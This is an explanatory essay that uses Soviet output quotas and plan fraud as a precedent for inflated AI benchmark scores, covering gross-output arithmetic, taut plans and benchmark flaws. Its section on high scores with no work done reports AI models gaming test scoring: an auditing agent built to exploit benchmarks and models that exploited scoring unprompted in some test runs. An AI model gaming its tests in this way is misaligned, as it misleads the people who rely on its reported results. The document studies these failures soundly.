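# Soviet output quotas and false plan reports as a precedent for inflated AI benchmark results

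## Plans, benchmarks and the argument that links them

From the end of the 1920s, the Soviet state set output targets for each factory, and it paid and promoted managers according to how far they met them. Many managers who fell short reported goods that did not exist. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have a looser kind of target. They compete over scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, and often run the tests and publish the scores themselves. The argument for treating the Soviet experience as a precedent is that AI scores are inflated for the same reasons that Soviet output reports were.

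Soviet plan reports and AI benchmark results both reflect real achievement. Soviet national output doubled between 1928 and 1937, according to *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of research in Stalin's archives. AI models now complete work they could not do a few years ago. The dispute is about how much the reported figures overstate the results.

### How a plan came down and a report went up

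The Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party, was at the top of the planning system. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) found from the government's own files that in the 1930s the Politburo worked with very broad figures, such as the total output of heavy industry or the volume of freight. It decided the investment budget itself but seldom set targets for individual products other than grain.

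Gosplan, the state planning commission, turned these figures into draft targets for each ministry. In the mid-1930s it had about 700 specialists to cover the whole economy. Each ministry's planning department, usually 50 to 100 people, split the targets among the ministry's main administrations, each of which oversaw a branch such as metals or wool. Each main administration then gave tasks to its enterprises, the individual factories and mines, each of which had its own plan and a manager answerable for it.

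Enterprises then bargained over the figures, citing broken equipment or asking the main administration to shift work to another plant. The ministry added up the results, Gosplan and the government approved the totals, and "final" targets went back down to the enterprises. Much of this happened after the plan period had begun. The metals administration approved most of its enterprises' 1937 plans only in August or September of that year.

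A plan, or quota, was the output that an enterprise was legally required to deliver in a given period. Planners stated it in rubles at fixed prices for most of industry, and in weight or volume for food and timber. Markevich and Gregory found that enterprises in the 1930s worked to little more than a volume of output and a list of products, although textbooks describe a plan that also covered costs, labour and technology. Officials often filled in those other parts afterwards to satisfy the reporting rules. Nearly every plan in the ministry archives is labelled "draft" or "preliminary". When Gregory and Harrison wrote, researchers had found only one finalised annual plan there, for light industry in 1939.

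So a manager was legally answerable for a target that could change while he was working towards it. Halfway through the second quarter of 1937, the metals administration raised the Dzerzhinsky works' quarterly plan for marketed output by 30 percent. Targets could also be lowered, so a manager could plead for a smaller one instead of lying about the result. The administration refused several such requests that year, but it backed changes to the pig-iron plans of three factories that had repairs to make.

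A director whose monthly output fell even one percentage point short of the target lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 percent, according to earlier interview research reported in *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010). Repeated failure could end in a reprimand or a worse posting.

The enterprise reported its results upwards on standard forms from the central statistical office. According to Grossman's *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System* (1960), output figures were due within days of the end of a period, fuller monthly and quarterly accounts within 15 days, and the annual report by 25 January. The statistical office was part of Gosplan for most of the 1930s and 1940s and became a separate body in August 1948. Grossman suspected that its officials pressed harder for promptness than for accuracy, because promptness is easier to check.

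The centre (the leadership and its planning, statistical and control bodies in Moscow) used the same figures to check whether enterprises had met their plans, draw up the next plans, allocate materials, and decide rewards and penalties. The people it rewarded or punished also helped to compile those figures. Grossman thought this was perhaps the greatest defect in the system, though he added that heavy penalties and several institutional checks limited the damage. Stalin knew of the problem. According to Gregory and Harrison's reading of the archives, he kept Gosplan free of responsibility for production so that at least its officials would have no reason to deceive him.

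### What a benchmark is and who runs it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, distinguishes the test dataset from the metric. The dataset pairs inputs, such as mathematics questions, with the answers its makers count as correct. The metric turns a model's answers into a score, often the percentage right. Researchers call the model with the best score "state of the art".

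Developers run benchmarks repeatedly while they build a model because the tests are fairly cheap and quick, and the scores are then central to the model's release and marketing. Regulators have also started to use benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act gives them a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so a high score can attract customers but also place legal duties on the developer.

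A benchmark score depends on the model and on the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget that the tester chose. Suppose a model answers each of a benchmark's 200 questions once and gets 120 right, a score of 60 percent. If the tester lets it answer every question five times and takes its most frequent answer, it might get 136 right, or 68 percent. If the tester counts a question as solved when any of the five attempts is correct, it might get 160, or 80 percent. All three scores are true of the same model, so comparing one company's 80 percent with another's 60 percent tells a reader very little without knowing how each company tested.

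A self-reported score is one that the model's developer measured and published. The developer picks the setup, knows what went into the training data, can test versions that outsiders never see, and decides which results to release. An outside tester, such as a university group or a government institute, usually puts many models through the same setup, which makes comparisons fairer. But an outside tester may get less out of a model than its developer can, for example by withholding a tool that the model needs. A developer's score that exceeds an outsider's is therefore weak evidence of inflation until someone has compared the setups. Outside testers are not fully independent either. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay on the oversight of AI, argues that the same competitive pressures shape both the models and the means of assessing them.

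### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People who compare quotas with benchmarks usually appeal to one of two "laws". Both are narrower than their reputations.

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, put forward his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. It states that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He based it on the experience of central banks, which had begun to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Of the several ways to measure a country's money, each bank chose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

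Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no theory. It concerns a relationship between two quantities. He did not claim that the targeted number would be false, that it would rise, or that anyone would lie about it. A central bank's money figures could be accurate and still become a poorer guide to inflation. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities. It omits Goodhart's qualifier "tend to". Goodhart's one remark that bears on reporting was that authorities that have set a target often want to show success, and may go easy on people they see manipulating the outcome.

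Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, addressed dishonesty more directly in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely the indicator is to distort and corrupt the activity it is meant to track. Among his examples were teaching contractors in Texarkana, whose pay depended on their pupils' gains in test scores and who taught the answers to questions on the final test. A few lines later he discussed Western studies of Soviet factories, so the comparison between Soviet quotas and test scores is about half a century old.

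Campbell did not say how large the corruption would be or claim that it would affect every indicator. He thought that the census and the cost-of-living index had stayed fairly free of it, and he wanted researchers to find out why. He also called his evidence mostly anecdotal.

Since then both names have come to cover several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four. In the "regressional" case a score *M* equals the true quality *G* plus random noise:

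*M* = *G* + noise

Choosing the highest *M* partly selects for luck. If quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally widely, then on average half of a high scorer's lead over the mean is noise. With a mean of 50, a model that scores 70 probably deserves about 60. In the "extremal" case, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. In the "causal" case, the judge's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher drills general exam technique and two tests that used to agree no longer do. Other people exploit the measure for their own aims only in the "adversarial" case, which is where Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law. Citing Goodhart's law therefore does not by itself show that anyone has reported falsely.

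### The argument from precedent

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Those who judge success go by a number, and the number can rise without the result they want.
2. The target exceeds what the party under judgement can deliver in time, and missing it is costly.
3. The party under judgement produces the number, and others cannot or do not check it.
4. Under these conditions reported numbers overstate results, and they do so more as pressure grows.

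Conclusion: self-reported AI results are inflated in the same way.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a situation, and premise 4 is a generalisation about what happens in it. The Soviet record is the main evidence for premise 4. The conclusion follows only if AI developers are in the same situation, so each of the first three premises needs support from both Soviet industry and AI.

Few people would dispute premise 1 in either setting. Premise 2 is harder to apply to AI companies. A Soviet director's superiors gave him a legally binding target, whereas no ministry sets a score for an AI company to reach. The closest thing it has to a target is the best result a rival has published, and the consequences of missing it are commercial. A rival's score, if reported honestly, also shows that someone could reach it, which a Soviet director could not assume about his plan.

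Premise 3 combines two separate conditions, "cannot check" and "do not check", which need different explanations. Harrison points out that false output reports were plain lies and that the factory waiting for the goods would notice at once. The lie lasted only if that factory agreed to keep quiet. An outsider with access to an AI model can rerun a public benchmark but cannot inspect the training data or the test runs that the developer chose not to publish.

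Premise 4 also contains two claims, that reports overstated results and that the overstatement grew with pressure from the centre. The first could be true without the second, because reports might overstate results by the same margin every year however hard the centre pushed. Exposed frauds would support the first claim, but the second needs evidence from periods of greater and lesser pressure.

### Four meanings of "inflated"

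People call a figure inflated for at least four reasons, and evidence for one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

Sometimes the measure is poor, even though nobody misreports the results. Soviet gross output included the value of materials an enterprise bought from others, so a factory could raise its figure by using more expensive metal. Among AI benchmarks, Eriksson and colleagues mention the problem of tests that treat English as representative of culture as a whole. A model could do very well on such a test and still answer questions about life in Vietnam poorly.

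Working to raise a measured figure differs from false reporting because it produces something real. In August 1937 the Petrovsky factory asked to cut output from a furnace because repairs were overdue. According to Markevich and Gregory, the metals administration refused, told the factory to postpone the repair, and insisted on the full quarterly plan for tinplate. Any tinplate the factory then rolled was real, even if the delay damaged the furnace. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Those solutions were also real, but the score alone doesn't show what they cost.

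Selective reporting misleads through the choice of which true figures to publish. A steelworks might meet its tonnage plan, badly overrun its costs, and tell the newspapers only about the tonnage. A developer might test ten versions of a model, get scores between 61 and 70, and publish only the 70. Some of that 70 will be due to luck, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case.

False reporting means stating a result that did not occur. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of an enterprise that owes 100 tons of steel, claims 100 and delivers 70. The missing 30 tons are *pripiski*, fictitious output the manager adds to the report so that the plan appears fulfilled. The benchmark equivalent would be a developer announcing a score of 85 percent for a model that solved 140 of 200 questions, or 70 percent.

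The line between a false report and a damaged measure is not always clear. Harrison counts it as plan fraud when a manager met the quota from old stock without telling the planners, even though every ton was real. Parts of several standard benchmarks accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, which damaged them as measures of the model, but OpenAI's technical report disclosed the problem, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts.

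The argument depends heavily on the last four words of its conclusion, "in the same way". *Pripiski* were lies about quantities. If AI developers mostly choose flattering setups and publish their best runs, their scores may badly mislead customers, but Soviet fraud would not be a precedent for what they did. A defender of the argument has to find false reporting among AI developers or show that much of the inflation in Soviet figures came from milder practices like these.

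## How output and test scores can rise without the result wanted

Premise 1 holds if a figure can rise, without anyone lying, while the people who wanted the result get nothing more. That depends on what the figure counts, so the Soviet case starts with how gross output was calculated.

### The arithmetic of gross output

Soviet statisticians kept their basic accounts of total industrial production in gross value, as Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *Appendix F*, to a study of Soviet industrial growth, point out. For a single enterprise, gross output (*val* in Russian) was the sum of two parts:

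gross output = materials bought + value of the work done on them

Suppose a factory buys steel for 80 rubles, does 20 rubles' worth of work on it and reports output of 100 rubles. The next year it makes the same product from steel that costs 160 rubles. The work is still worth 20 rubles, but reported output rises 80 percent, to 180 rubles. If the plan was 150 rubles, the manager would have missed it by a third with the cheaper steel, but beat it by a fifth by switching. The report is accurate, though the customer may have gained only a heavier product.

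Between 1928 and 1950, planners valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27", according to *Prices, Planners, and Producers*. The manager therefore could not get from 100 to 180 just by waiting for steel prices to rise. He had to use more steel or a more expensive grade, although the pricing of new products left some room for hidden inflation.

Reorganisation could also raise the total. Suppose a ministry splits the original factory in two, so that the first half turns the steel into parts and the second assembles them.

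| | Materials bought (rubles) | Work done (rubles) | Gross output (rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factory | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Parts factory | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Assembly factory | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| The two halves together | | 20 | 190 |

The parts factory and the assembly factory both report correctly, but the ministry's total nearly doubles. The 80 rubles of steel are counted twice, once in the parts factory's output and again in the assembly factory's, as part of the price of the parts. A ministry that merged two such plants to save money would appear to lose almost half its output.

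### What each indicator rewarded

Planners also set targets in physical units, and these had their own biases. The British economist Alec Nove gave the classic account in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958). A success indicator is the figure by which superiors judge a manager, and Nove argued that managers produce more of whatever it counts. Targets in rubles favour costly materials, targets in tons favour heavy products, and targets in ton-kilometres, a common measure for transport, favour long hauls. A lorry depot that delivers 10 tons of bricks to a building site records 1,000 ton-kilometres if the brickworks is 100 kilometres away, but only 200 if it is 20 kilometres away.

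Steel provides the best-documented cases. A report on Soviet steel construction in the CIA's declassified files describes small-profile steel as almost unobtainable because mills preferred to roll heavy profiles to beat their annual plans. In *The Soviet Economic System* (1977), Nove wrote that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick for a similar reason.

*The Product Mix* (1962), by Nutter and colleagues, quotes official figures that the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, gave the Communist Party's Central Committee in July 1955. In 1954 the iron and steel ministry had beaten its plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tons, but had fallen short by 155,000 tons on scarce special steel sections, 85,000 tons on rolled wire and 25,000 tons on rolled wheels. Those shortfalls total 265,000 tons, so to finish 173,000 tons ahead, the mills must have rolled at least 438,000 tons more of other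 products than planned. Bulganin described the same pattern in three machinery ministries, one of which had beaten its overall plan while failing to deliver enough power transformers and large electric motors.

The mills may have missed those items because they avoided awkward sections, which added tonnage more slowly than plain ones, or because they lacked the equipment to roll them. Bulganin's figures are consistent with both explanations. The CIA report supports the first, but it is one account of the trade and gives no quantities.

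Smaller cases also fit Nove's account. Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a forum for checking popular claims, cite the book *Planning Problems in the USSR* on a factory in Tambov that put off making a better type of chemical equipment because the new models were lighter and its plan was measured in tons. They also quote the sociologist Myles Kelleher on a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes when men's shoes in a range of sizes would have been more useful. Small shoes take less leather, so the factory got more pairs out of its allotment and earned a bonus.

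Quality was harder to measure than output in pairs or tons, and official standards could be very lax. Nutter and colleagues note that, under rules a Soviet trade journal discussed in 1936, inspectors classed a bolt of woollen cloth as defective only if it had more than 120 holes and 240 spots or stains. For cotton the limits were eight holes and seventeen spots in 35 to 40 metres.

Nove himself warned against building too much on such examples. The Soviet press printed many complaints about bad goods, but the authorities chose when to publish them, sometimes to start a campaign and perhaps sometimes to discredit a minister. He also thought much of the shoddy work came from rapid industrialisation, which had filled the factories with half-trained former peasants. He wrote that visitors whose hotel door handles came off should not assume Soviet locomotives were just as bad, because door handles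 had no priority.

Nutter and colleagues accepted most of this but found the warning too strong, since Soviet goods were generally plainer, less varied and of lower quality than Western ones. They tell of a Western artillery officer who admired the guns of a Soviet anti-aircraft battery during a wartime air raid, then broke a dozen Soviet matches trying to light his pipe. The contrast supports part of Nove's case. Planners measured most of industry by gross output, so the indicator alone can't explain why some branches did good work and others did not. Gross output didn't measure quality, but in favoured branches other pressures seem to have made producers attend to it.

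### The nail factory

In the best-known example, Soviet planners set a factory a target for the number of nails it makes, and it produces huge quantities of tiny ones. When the planners change the target to weight, the factory makes enormous spikes instead.

Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange traced the story of the Soviet nail factory to two sources. One is a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which they date to issue 5 of 1954. It shows a gigantic nail hanging from a crane. A worker asks who needs it, and the manager replies that this doesn't matter, because the factory has immediately met its plan. The other source is a 1957 report in *Newsweek*, which places the factory at "Kubishev" on the Volga, presumably Kuibyshev, now Samara. In that version, the target was first set by the number of nails, so the manager made only small ones. After builders complained that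 they had no large nails, the authorities set the target by weight, and he made only large ones. He never made medium nails because they were never the easiest way to meet the target.

No contributor found a Soviet document about the factory, its name or its manager's name. *Newsweek* may have picked up a joke that was already three years old, or, as one commenter points out, the cartoonist may have exaggerated a real case. On this evidence the factory is unproven, and the giant nail was a joke. Bulganin's 438,000 tons can serve as a Soviet example of the problem instead.

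### What a benchmark score leaves out

A nail has an obvious use, but many AI benchmarks claim to measure something vaguer, such as reasoning or safety, which their makers often do not define. In *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that the test measured what its name implied. The review does not establish Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless, because a test with no stated definition may still separate good models from bad ones. But a buyer has no particular reason to assume that it does.

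Safety tests provide a close parallel to the factory that switched to more expensive steel. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise and fall with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore publish a better safety score after training a more capable model, without working on safety specifically, which critics call "safetywashing".

Most scores are also a poor measure of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they got credit only for consistent success across repeated attempts and close variants. The drop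 was far larger for weaker models. One succeeded consistently on only 18.6 percent of the groups, although every model in that comparison could solve at least 98.5 percent of them when one success was enough.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right will get four in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). The single-try score was accurate, but a company planning to let a model process invoices unsupervised needs to know how reliably it gets a run of answers right.

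The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on simple tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and kept only questions where failure would look absurd. Even so, the best models were nearly perfect on a single try. Their remaining mistakes were mostly on visual tasks, which accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers.

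### High scores with no work done

An AI agent can also score highly on a test without doing any of the work it sets. In 2026 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an automated agent to look for weaknesses in agent benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out a job on a computer, such as repairing a program or finding its way around a website. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks audited without solving a single task. It could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. In an earlier round covering eight benchmarks, the agent scored 100 percent on six, and its lowest score was 73 percent, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

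The audit directly proves premise 1 for those benchmarks, because the Berkeley agent got top scores without producing any of the result wanted. No Soviet indicator was quite so loose, since a factory that made its sheet steel too heavy still produced steel. But the agent was built to exploit the scoring, so its success is not evidence that any developer's published score came about in the same way.

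Estimates of how often models exploit scoring unprompted vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as finding that two models from 2025 did so in more than 30 percent of test runs. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, was harder to exploit because its designers kept the grading in a separate system that the model could not reach. They reviewed all 2,912 runs by 14 models and found eight scores that came from exploits. Setting those eight to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. The reviewers add that they could have missed some attempts.

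Designers can often repair a weak benchmark once its flaws are known. Wang and colleagues cut the share of exploitable tasks in four of the better-designed benchmarks from nearly all to less than a tenth. In two of the four, they fixed every flaw they knew of within three rounds of repair.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Some benchmarks work well for a while and then stop working. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model real problem reports from 12 public software projects. The model must change the project's code to fix each problem, and hidden tests then check the change. Some of the problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

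In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved reliably in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one case the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name failed. In another, the description covered only one of three bugs that the original programmers had fixed together, but the tests checked all three.

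These faults make models look worse than they are. (Wang and colleagues say the audit found tests that wrong solutions could pass, which is the reverse of its main finding.) But the faults also change what a higher score means. About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent, not far above the best published result. To score much higher, a model would have to guess what the original programmers did or have memorized it.

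OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on at least one of them drew on knowledge of a later version of the software. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The whole gain of the previous half-year was six points, which amounts to only 30 problems.

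OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. Its automated review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and its human reviewers found 249. By then the best models were passing 80.3 percent of the tasks, or about 587. By the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on tasks OpenAI considered broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass.

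### When a flawed measure still tracks real gains

Defenders of output figures and test scores can accept all of this and still trust the trend. Premise 1 is only that the number *can* rise without the result wanted, which doesn't show that any particular rise happened that way. SWE-Bench Pro is a good example of scores rising along with the result.

In eight months, models went from passing 23.3 percent of the benchmark's tasks to passing 80.3 percent, or from about 170 tasks to 587. Under the assumptions least favourable to the models, 249 tasks were broken, the later models passed all of them, and the earlier models passed none. Even then, the later models solved 338 sound tasks, compared with at most 170 for the earlier ones. Remembered answers could account for some of the difference, but OpenAI had recommended the benchmark partly because such cases were rarer there than in SWE-bench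 Verified. The 80.3 percent figure deserves little trust, but the evidence still supports the claim that models became much better at these tasks.

Counting the steel a factory uses in its gross output overstates the work done but doesn't distort growth, as long as steel and work keep the same proportion. If a factory goes from 20 rubles of work on 80 rubles of steel to 30 rubles of work on 120 rubles of steel, its reported output rises from 100 to 150 rubles. Output and work both rise by 50 percent. Likewise, a benchmark with some bad questions can still rank models correctly if the questions hurt them all about equally, or if the models' scores are far enough apart. In *OWE-Bench*, there were too few exploited scores to change any model's rank.

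This defence weakens as scores approach the top. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release, and nothing in the audit contradicts that. While models were still failing hundreds of sound problems, most of the available gains were real. Once they had solved nearly all of those, faulty problems made up much of what was left, and the test became a poor guide to further progress. A rise from 30 to 60 percent is therefore better evidence of improvement than a rise from 78 to 81.

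It also weakens when the people being judged can change the proportions. A manager short of his target could switch to more expensive steel in the very year when central planners most needed to know how much work his factory could do. Nutter and colleagues thought the quality of Soviet goods varied with pressure in this way. Quality seems to have worsened during the first five-year plan, which began in 1928, and improved in most branches during the second, when planning became more realistic. They judged that it probably fell again in the late 1930s, and complaints multiplied around the end of 1956 after a year of trouble in meeting a new plan.

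Much of their evidence is press criticism, which Nove distrusted and the authorities could turn on and off. A decree of July 1940 is harder to attribute to a newspaper campaign. It made producing defective or incomplete goods a crime equivalent to sabotage, punishable by five to eight years in prison.

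## Targets set above what could be done

Premise 2 claims that the target was more than those being judged could deliver in time, and that missing it had serious consequences for them. The First Five-Year Plan is a good test of the first claim because the Soviet government published the targets and economists have since worked out whether anyone could have met them.

A congress of Soviets approved the plan in May 1929, though it had nominally begun in October 1928. Siegelbaum recounts in *Year of Great Change* that planners had offered the Communist Party two versions that spring. The cautious version called for investment to rise by 151 percent in five years, but the party chose the other, which called for 228 percent. Over the next year, party leaders raised many of the targets again and cut the time allowed to about four years.

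| | Output, 1927–28 | Original target, 1932–33 | Raised target | Output, 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal (million tons) | 35 | 75 | 95–105 | 65 |
| Pig iron (million tons) | 3.3 | 10 | 15–16 | 6.2 |
| Steel (million tons) | 4.0 | 10.4 | 19.5 | 5.9 |
| Woollen cloth (million metres) | 97 | 270 | – | 93 |

The raised steel target comes from the American magazine Time. The 1932 figures for coal and pig iron come from a table that Dunayevskaya, a Marxist critic of Stalin, compiled from Gosplan's reports. The other figures are from Soviet plans and statistics.

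Pig-iron output nearly doubled but reached only 62 percent of the original target and about 40 percent of the raised one. Mills made less woollen cloth than before the plan began. Collectivisation had destroyed much of the sheep flock, and the government had cut wool imports to pay for machinery. Planners did not raise the target for cloth because they were by then lowering their targets for textiles.

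### How Stalin could report 93.7 percent

In January 1933, Stalin told the party's Central Committee that industry had fulfilled 93.7 percent of the plan in little more than four years (*The Results of the First Five-Year Plan*, 1933). But steel output was 43 percent below even the original target.

Part of the explanation is that Stalin measured results against the plan of May 1929 and ignored the higher targets he had since demanded. He also had a fair point about time, because the original targets were for the year ending in September 1933, nine months after he stopped counting.

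His use of a total in rubles explains the rest. The plan called for machinery worth 4.7 billion rubles, and industry reported 7.4 billion, or 157 percent of the target. In the total, the extra 2.7 billion offset large shortfalls in cloth and steel. Some of the machinery was certainly real, and the country imported steel to build it. But an industry so short of metal is unlikely to have beaten its machinery plan by more than half. Planners calculated the totals in 1926–27 prices. Many of the machines were new products with no price from that year, and managers had every reason to ask for a high one.

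The same gap between total output and the output of individual products lasted for decades. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) found that Soviet planners worked mainly in physical units, while the statistical office reported results in rubles that included hidden inflation and double-counting. The 1977 plan called for industry to grow by 5.6 percent, and it reportedly grew by 5.7 percent. Only two industrial ministries missed their plans, yet output fell short for more than two-thirds of the products with published figures.

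Stalin could reach a figure near 94 percent without anyone reporting steel that didn't exist. The figure was badly misleading, mostly because it relied on a poor measure and a conveniently chosen target.

### Whether anyone could have met the plan

A missed target may only show that a country had bad luck or bad managers. The Soviet Union had plenty of bad luck in these years, including a world depression that cut the price of its exports, and it badly harmed itself by forcing peasants into collective farms. In *The Overambitious First Soviet Five-Year Plan* (1973), the economist Hunter asked whether the plan of May 1929 could have worked without these setbacks.

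Hunter divided the economy into six sectors, including industry, agriculture and construction, and took the plan's own optimistic assumptions as given. Each sector could produce only as much as its buildings and equipment allowed, and new capacity took years to build. To produce more in 1932, a sector had to spend 8 percent of the cost of the new capacity in 1928, 16 percent in 1929, 41 percent in 1930 and 35 percent in 1931. Resources used for building could not go to households, but the plan also called for household consumption to rise by 43 percent.

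He then used linear programming, which searches for combinations of outputs that fit within a set of limits. No combination met all the targets in five years, or when he extended the plan to six, seven or eight years.

The targets for factories and equipment could have been met in five years if households had consumed much less, an outcome Hunter compared to an operation that succeeds although the patient dies. Consumption would have had to fall by about a quarter, from 21.2 billion rubles in 1928 to about 15.7 billion in 1929, and stay low until the final year.

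Hunter was generous to the planners in treating all the capacity within a sector as interchangeable, as if a cotton mill could make steel. But Davies and Wheatcroft, in *Further Thoughts on the First Soviet Five-Year Plan*, found that he was too hard on them in two other ways. He left out the plan's expectation that construction costs would fall faster than other production costs, and he assumed that extending an old factory took as long as building a new one. They concluded that he had exaggerated how far the targets contradicted one another.

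They nevertheless agreed that the plan was not feasible, because its assumptions were fantasy. Planners began with the output and investment they wanted, then calculated how far costs must fall to pay for it, and how far productivity must rise to bring costs down. By this calculation, each industrial worker would produce 110 percent more within five years, but nobody had shown how this could be done.

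Some leaders could see the problem in advance. *From realism to utopia* (Khanin, 2022) describes a check that Nikolai Bukharin, then a member of the Politburo, published in September 1928. Bukharin compared the next year's building programme with the expected supply of 11 materials and found enough of only one, chalk. Khanin calculates that the average shortfall was 12.5 percent, and for one kind of steel beam it was nearly 30 percent. He infers that builders had no choice but to distort their reports, though these shortages don't prove that they did.

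Pressure for high targets came from below as well as from the top. According to Davies and Wheatcroft, until late 1927 party members in Gosplan were trying to persuade the Politburo that industry could grow faster, and industry officials called for more investment. By the time planners were drafting the final version of the plan, the pressure was coming from the Politburo. *Disappearance of Planning in the Plan*, another contribution to the debate over Hunter's article, describes planners who gave in to that pressure and then had to make the figures balance somehow.

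### The case for taut plans

A taut plan sets an enterprise's output target at or above the most it can produce with the supplies it can expect. Soviet leaders had reasonable grounds for setting such plans.

Soviet planners didn't know how much each factory could produce, while its manager did and had good reason to understate it. Suppose a factory can produce 100 tons a month but its manager admits to only 80. If planners set a target of 80, they get 80 and don't learn that the factory can produce more. If they set 105, the manager may produce 98 and miss his plan, but the country has 18 more tons and the planners know he understated capacity. On this view, some missed targets are a sign that targets are high enough, because a plan that every factory meets probably leaves capacity unused. Stalin also argued that the country had to industrialise fast enough to resist an attack.

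But a factory also uses its target to decide how much coal and ore to request. If the planners set a target of 150, the manager will request supplies for 150, and every other manager with an inflated plan will do the same. There won't be enough for all of them. Some factories will receive fuel they can't use because they have no ore, while others will have ore and no fuel. The waste is easier to see in construction. A ministry with enough steel for five plants can finish five, but if it starts ten to meet its plan, it may end the year with ten unfinished buildings and no extra output.

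Hunter accepted that ambitious targets could motivate people up to a point, and asked where that point was. His account of the early 1930s suggests that the Soviet Union had passed it. Construction grew by 80 percent between 1928 and 1931, but stopped growing in 1932 and fell by about 14 percent in 1933. When the leadership declared the plan complete, most of the large projects were unfinished. Rail and other transport traffic had grown far beyond the plan, and unshipped freight piled up for years.

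This is suggestive evidence at best, because the crisis in agriculture came at the same time and would have hurt industry under any plan. Hunter also calculated what a gentler policy might have achieved. With household consumption about 9 percent below its 1928 level and a schedule of eight years, the economy could have had 83 billion rubles' worth of buildings and equipment by the start of 1934. The plan's target was 88.5 billion by the start of 1933. By 1936 the total would have reached about 150 billion.

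Hunter warned that these paths looked easier than they would have been. His model also can't settle the argument about effort, because it assumes that people work equally well whatever the target. If high targets led managers to use capacity they had been hiding, the model would not capture that. It does show that physical limits would have made the full plan impossible at the productivity levels it assumed.

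### Targets that moved

By 1932 the leadership had quietly lowered its target for pig iron. That year's plan called for 9 million tons, well below the 15 to 16 million of the raised five-year target. Time reported that at the end of the year furnaces were producing 17,000 tons a day against a plan of 25,000. In 1931, according to the exiled revolutionary Trotsky (1932), they had produced 4.9 million tons against a plan of 7.9 million.

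An official could honestly report the 1932 output of 6.2 million tons as 69 percent of the annual plan, 62 percent of the original five-year target, or 40 percent of the raised one.

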